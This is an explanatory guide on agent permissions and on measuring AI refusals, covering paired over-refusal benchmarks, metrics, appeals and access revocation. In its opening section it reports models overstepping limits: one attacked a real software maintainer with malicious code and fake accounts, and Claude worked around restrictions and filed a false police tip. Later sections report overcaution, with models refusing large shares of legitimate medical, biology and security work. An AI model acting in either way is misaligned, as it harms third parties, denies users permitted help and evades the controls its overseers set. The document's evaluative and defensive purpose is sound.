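OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, leave users to decide much of what the agents can access. Fortune reported in December 2026, in "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...", that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a person connects. OpenAI had just opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, who have no IT department to limit the agents' permissions for them. Connecting a main email account can also give an agent a way into other accounts, because their password-reset links are sent there. A cautious user could connect a second email address and a payment card with a low limit, but the agent could not then handle most of their mail.

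Other incidents this year happened during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute described one in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In a July test with live internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often, so this information was no substitute for blocking the connection.

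Anthropic reported on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." covered one case of unintended action, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but nobody detected and reported the incident for two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

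Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents a repeat but also rules out tests that need the real web. Narrower permissions might have been enough for many of those tests. For example, a browsing tool that can fetch pages but not submit forms would probably have stopped the false tip while still letting the model read the site. It wouldn't prevent every unwanted change, because on some badly designed sites just opening a link changes something. For tests that need to submit forms, Anthropic could allow only sites whose owners have agreed, and have someone check the submission log daily.

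## Testing the limits and counting their cost

A good test of a limit includes requests that the system should refuse and similar ones that it should answer. For example, a tester can easily check that a browsing tool can't submit forms by asking it to submit one. But that check wouldn't show whether the limit also stops the tool from opening any page with a search box, which would make the tool almost useless.

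### Building paired tests

XSTest, the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal, used 250 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, and OR-Bench later expanded the approach to 80,000. Newer tests match honest requests with riskier ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests, and the requests in each set differ only in their target. One set asks for a protein that binds to a human receptor, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin. If a model refuses only the last, the target is the likely reason.

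The legitimate requests in a test set take some care to write, because questions that sound harmless test very little. *CLINIC* (2025) has a model write medically safe questions that contain alarming words, such as a request to define the lethal dose of morphine. For security requests, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating five properties: how much the answer contributes to an attack, how great the risk is, how much the answer helps defenders, how often legitimate users make such requests, and how technically complex the request is.

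The tester then runs the whole set as each kind of user:

1. Mark which users should get an answer to each request, according to the written policy.
2. Create a test account for each kind of user, with the same login, grants and software that real users have.
3. Send every request from every account several times, each time in a new conversation.
4. Have a grader who can't see the account label each response as a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal.
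5. Repeat some requests with an expired grant, a missing role, or a role that the user merely claims to have.

The last step checks that the system denies access when the user's identity is unclear. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) includes similar cases, with mismatched, random and broken roles.

Suppose a provider sends 200 requests of each kind from an ordinary account and from a verified defender's account, with these invented results:

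| Request | Who should get an answer | Answered for ordinary user | Answered for defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure a home router | Everyone | 192 | 194 |
| Analyse a malware sample | Defenders | 30 | 168 |
| Attack a hospital | Nobody | 2 | 3 |

The grant raises the share of malware requests answered (the middle row) from 15% to 84% and hardly affects the other rows, as it should. If that share were the same for both accounts, the application might not be passing on the grant.

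The defender still has 38 of 400 permitted requests refused (9.5%), compared with 8 of 200 (4%) for the ordinary user. Defenders can therefore have a higher over-refusal rate even though they get many more answers. The test also counts 170 refusals of malware analysis for the ordinary account as correct, although some real people with ordinary accounts would be honest defenders who haven't been verified. The provider should count refusals of these defenders separately, since they result from the policy and improving the filter won't prevent them.

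### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Permitted requests refused ÷ permitted requests sent |
| Missed forbidden answers | Forbidden requests answered ÷ forbidden requests sent |
| Leakage between users | How much better than chance an observer can guess one user's secret from another user's answers |
| Tasks completed | Tasks finished correctly ÷ tasks attempted |
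| Delay | Extra time compared with the same system without the limit |
| Unused permissions | Permissions never used ÷ permissions granted |

Partial answers complicate the first two measures. On the riskiest third of RefusalBench requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% and partly answered 64%. A partial answer may be good controlled disclosure, or it may contain the harmful part with a warning. Graders should therefore record whether the answer contains the harmful part, as well as whether the model helped.

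To test for leakage, the tester can set up two copies of the staff assistant that differ only in what Leo earns. The tester asks both copies Priya's questions and checks whether an observer can tell which copy wrote which answer. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a much higher score means the salary affects what Priya sees. This test can catch hints that a search of Priya's answers for Leo's salary would miss.

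The number of completed tasks can fall sharply even if over-refusal is low, because one refusal may end a long job. If an agent needs 20 answers in a row and the system wrongly refuses 2% of requests, it will get all 20 only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Long delays can also be hard to see in an average. If a second check adds four seconds to 5% of requests, the average rises by only 0.2 seconds, so the tester should also report the slowest cases.

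### Choosing a point on the curve

Most limits have a setting that makes them stricter or looser. The tester can try several settings and plot each as a point, with the share of honest requests answered on the vertical axis and the share of forbidden requests answered on the horizontal axis. The best settings are towards the top left. Here are four invented ones:

| Setting | Honest requests answered | Forbidden requests answered | Difference |
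|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 79 points |
| B | 93% | 2% | 91 points |
| C | 90% | 4% | 86 points |
| D | 98% | 10% | 88 points |

B is a better choice than C because it answers more honest requests and fewer forbidden ones. The choice among the remaining settings depends on how much harm a forbidden answer could do if it got through. The simplest method is to use the threat profile to set a ceiling on the rate of forbidden answers, then take the most useful setting below it. A 2% ceiling leads to B, and a 1% ceiling leads to A.

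The last column is Youden's J, a common summary score, here in percentage points. It weights one point of over-refusal the same as one point of missed forbidden answers. That weighting might suit an assistant for office documents but not one that could help with a biological weapon. For the latter, A may be the right choice despite its score being the lowest.

*BioTIER* includes 398 biology requests that models should refuse when they come from the public and 144 that they should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the harmful requests but answered only 76.3% of the benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% and answered at least 86%. Switching from Sonnet's balance to Opus's would therefore reduce correct refusals by 1.5 percentage points and increase answers to benign requests by about 10. Most of the benign requests that Sonnet refused were close to the boundary with harmful ones,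 so ordinary biology students would notice less difference than those studying viruses.

### What a clean test proves

If a system refuses all 300 forbidden requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a million such requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 leaks a day. In general, when a test finds no failures, the true rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence.

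| Trials without a leak | Highest likely leak rate | Possible leaks per million forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Weidener and colleagues sent 15 clearly harmful requests to each of 19 models, five times each, and seven models refused all 75. Those models could still fail about 5% of the time, according to the paper's slightly more cautious formula. But repeating one request five times gives less information than sending five different requests. If a model always treats a request the same way, the test has only 15 independent trials, and a failure rate of 18% would be possible.

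Comparing two tiers or two versions also takes more requests than people expect. In one comparison from *SudoBench* (2026), which tests authorisation in agents, a change of conditions shifted the outcome one way in 12 cases and the other way in 4, a difference of 18 percentage points with a 95% interval from 0 to 33. The test could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 points or more. A company will probably need several hundred paired requests to tell whether a new filter makes a model 5 points less useful to its users.

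### Why determined people find more

A random test estimates how often a typical forbidden request succeeds, but an attacker needs only one that works. If 1 in 10,000 wordings gets past a filter, a random test of 300 wordings has about a 3% chance of including one that does. An attacker can learn from each refusal, then reuse and share any wording that works.

Failures also tend to cluster by subject. The four models that refused most in BioTIER each refused about 95% of the forbidden requests, but a single theme, which BioTIER doesn't name for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the ones they missed. Some of these models answered as many as 83% of the requests on that theme, so the safeguard would hardly hinder someone interested in it. Testers should therefore report the result for the worst subject as well as the average.

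They should also pay skilled people to look for failures, and report how much time and how many attempts it took to find the first serious one. If a team finds nothing in 200 hours, that is good evidence that the limits would hold against attackers with similar skill and patience, but not against a government that can keep trying for a year.

Attackers can also switch to another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 forbidden requests. BioTIER counts any substantive answer, however poor, so this doesn't prove that the model would be much help.

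### Security professionals

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so any refusal was a mistake. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, counting answers too vague to use. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system harder to attack), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, and none about reading logs.

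Requests with words like "exploit" or "payload" failed 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Claiming permission, or saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. These groups contained different tasks, so Campbell and colleagues also reworded refused requests to remove the claim, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, since a refused request sometimes succeeds on a second try.

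Anyone can type a claim to be authorised, so there is good reason for a model not to rely on it. A paired test can show whether authorisation from a verified account works better.

The models in this study date from 2024, so its rates are a poor guide to current models. For newer models, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* tells Claude Code users to expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session than with Fable 5. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, so the figure doesn't show how much more accurate the classifier is. Cisco Talos, a security research group, advises organisations to monitor refusal rates themselves. A security team could then keep a second model ready for the tasks its main one tends to refuse, instead of discovering those refusals during an attack.

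### Biologists

In RefusalBench, the models with the highest refusal rates were often poor at telling risky requests from benign ones:

| Model | Benign requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 79 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 67 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 4 points |

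On RefusalBench, the update from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 more than doubled refusals of benign requests but couldn't improve the score on dual-use requests, which was already 100%. The update might still have improved safety against disguised requests, which RefusalBench doesn't test. The benchmark's dual-use requests also describe legitimate research, so a provider with a tier for verified scientists shouldn't aim for a score of 100% in that tier.

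Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and wrote 46 that hide a hazard in the attached data. In one routine task, the agent is asked for molecules that bind to cobra toxin, much as an antivenom would. In the hazardous counterpart, the agent is asked how to produce a protein but is not told that the attached file describes a toxin.

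Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which suggests that the safeguards were reacting to wording rather than biology. Wintermute and colleagues don't regard every routine refusal as a mistake, because a cautious provider might choose to decline some of this work.

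They also recorded what caused each refusal. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. A developer without this breakdown might spend weeks rewriting a system prompt to fix refusals that come from a filter the prompt can't change.

### Medical users

The most severe over-refusal in these studies was in medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 and three other models on standard sets of medical questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

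| Test | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 | Highest rate among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 0% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| RareBench (rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% | 0% |

Fable 5 got 79.7% of MedQA questions right if refusals count as errors, and 96.6% of the questions it answered. Most of the refused questions concerned basic science rather than patients. On RareBench, which lists a patient's symptoms and asks for likely diagnoses, plainer wording recovered only 9.3% of the refused cases. The refusals weren't fully consistent. The model answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder, but refused a third.

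A weaker model should have answered the flagged requests, but Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of this in any of the 1,945 refusals they received through the API. Developers should therefore test through the same route their application will use.

The study appeared in July, before the August update that loosened the biology filters. With that update, Anthropic said it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could start using it sooner. The company didn't publish the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses, so outsiders can see the update's benefit but can't tell how much it reduced safety.

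Other medical tests found far fewer refusals. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Fable 5 refused 3 of 610 mental health conversations and Claude Opus 5 refused 10, while 18 other models refused none. Opus 5's refusals mostly involved psychiatric medication and questions from clinicians, so the few people affected may have had the most urgent need.

Refusal rates can also vary by language. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused no medical questions in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, a difference that an English-only test would have missed. Those were only six and eight refusals out of 400, though, and the newer GPT-5.4 refused just 0.06% across nine languages.

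### Repeating the tests and reviewing permissions

Test results can go out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same. BioTIER tested four models in May 2026 and again on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of forbidden requests in May and 73.5% in July, while GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed the same. All four models still answered about as many benign requests as before, so complaints from honest users would not have revealed the changes.

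A developer should rerun the paired tests on a schedule as well as after each announced update. A small set could run every night and the full set every month. The developer should keep some of the test requests private, because a provider could otherwise train its model on them and raise the score without making the model safer.

Permissions need a regular review too. Suppose Nadia's invoice assistant has 12 permissions, and a reviewer finds from the logs that it used 9 of them in the past three months. The other three are candidates for removal. One might be for the annual accounts, so the reviewer should ask Nadia before removing it, or replace it with a grant that starts in December and expires in January. The reviewer should also check how much each permission allows. If the largest payment in a year was $900, a cap of $2,000 may be higher than the assistant needs.

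### Appeals

Users can appeal a restriction only if they know about it. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that could make the model less effective, without telling the user, on requests about developing frontier language models (Willison, 2026). A researcher might have blamed the model, or their own idea, for poor results that the safeguard had caused. After an outcry, Anthropic, which told Fortune (2026) "We made the wrong tradeoff," made the safeguard visible.

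A useful block message includes the general rule that applied, a reference number, and a way to appeal. It shouldn't reveal exactly which words triggered the filter, since that would help attackers more than honest users. Someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should review the appeal by a stated deadline. If the block was a mistake, the reviewer restores access and adds the request to the half of the test set made up of honest requests.

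Appeals are a poor way to estimate over-refusal because most blocked users give up or use another product. The provider should also review a random sample of blocks that nobody contested.

Some cases are hard to decide from the conversation alone. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on scientists whose research with Claude could have aided weapons development. Anthropic disrupted the work but could not determine whether it was legitimate. An appeal lets a scientist in this position supply evidence missing from the conversation, such as approval from a university's safety committee. If the possible harm is severe, the provider can keep access suspended during the appeal.

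### Withdrawing access after an incident

When something goes wrong, the company should first stop the harmful action with the narrowest control that reliably works. If Nadia's assistant pays a forged invoice, the company can switch off its payment tool but still let it read invoices. If nobody knows how the mistake happened, it is safer to suspend the whole assistant. The company must revoke refresh tokens as well as access tokens. It should also keep the logs, check what the assistant read, and delete any saved answers or memories that contain data it shouldn't have.

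A company can practise revoking access by doing so on a test account and timing how long the account's requests take to start failing. If a service accepts access tokens until they expire, a one-hour token could keep working for up to an hour after the company revokes access.

Before restoring access, the company should add the incident to its tests and run the honest requests as well, because emergency fixes are often too broad. For example, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return in July flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

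### Symptoms and likely faults

| Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Verified users get the same refusals as the public | The application doesn't pass on the grant, or the filter ignores it |
| Refusals change although the application hasn't | The provider has changed the model or its filters |
| Most missed answers concern one subject | The filter's rules or training examples leave that subject out |
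| Short questions work but long tasks fail | A small refusal rate at every step adds up |
| A user sees facts from a file they can't open | The application reuses saved answers or memories without checking rights |
| People approve every prompt within a second | The agent asks about too many harmless actions |
| Tests find no leaks, but users soon do | The test was too small, or nobody tried to break the system |
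| Few people appeal, but many stop using the product | The blocks are invisible, or appeals take too long |
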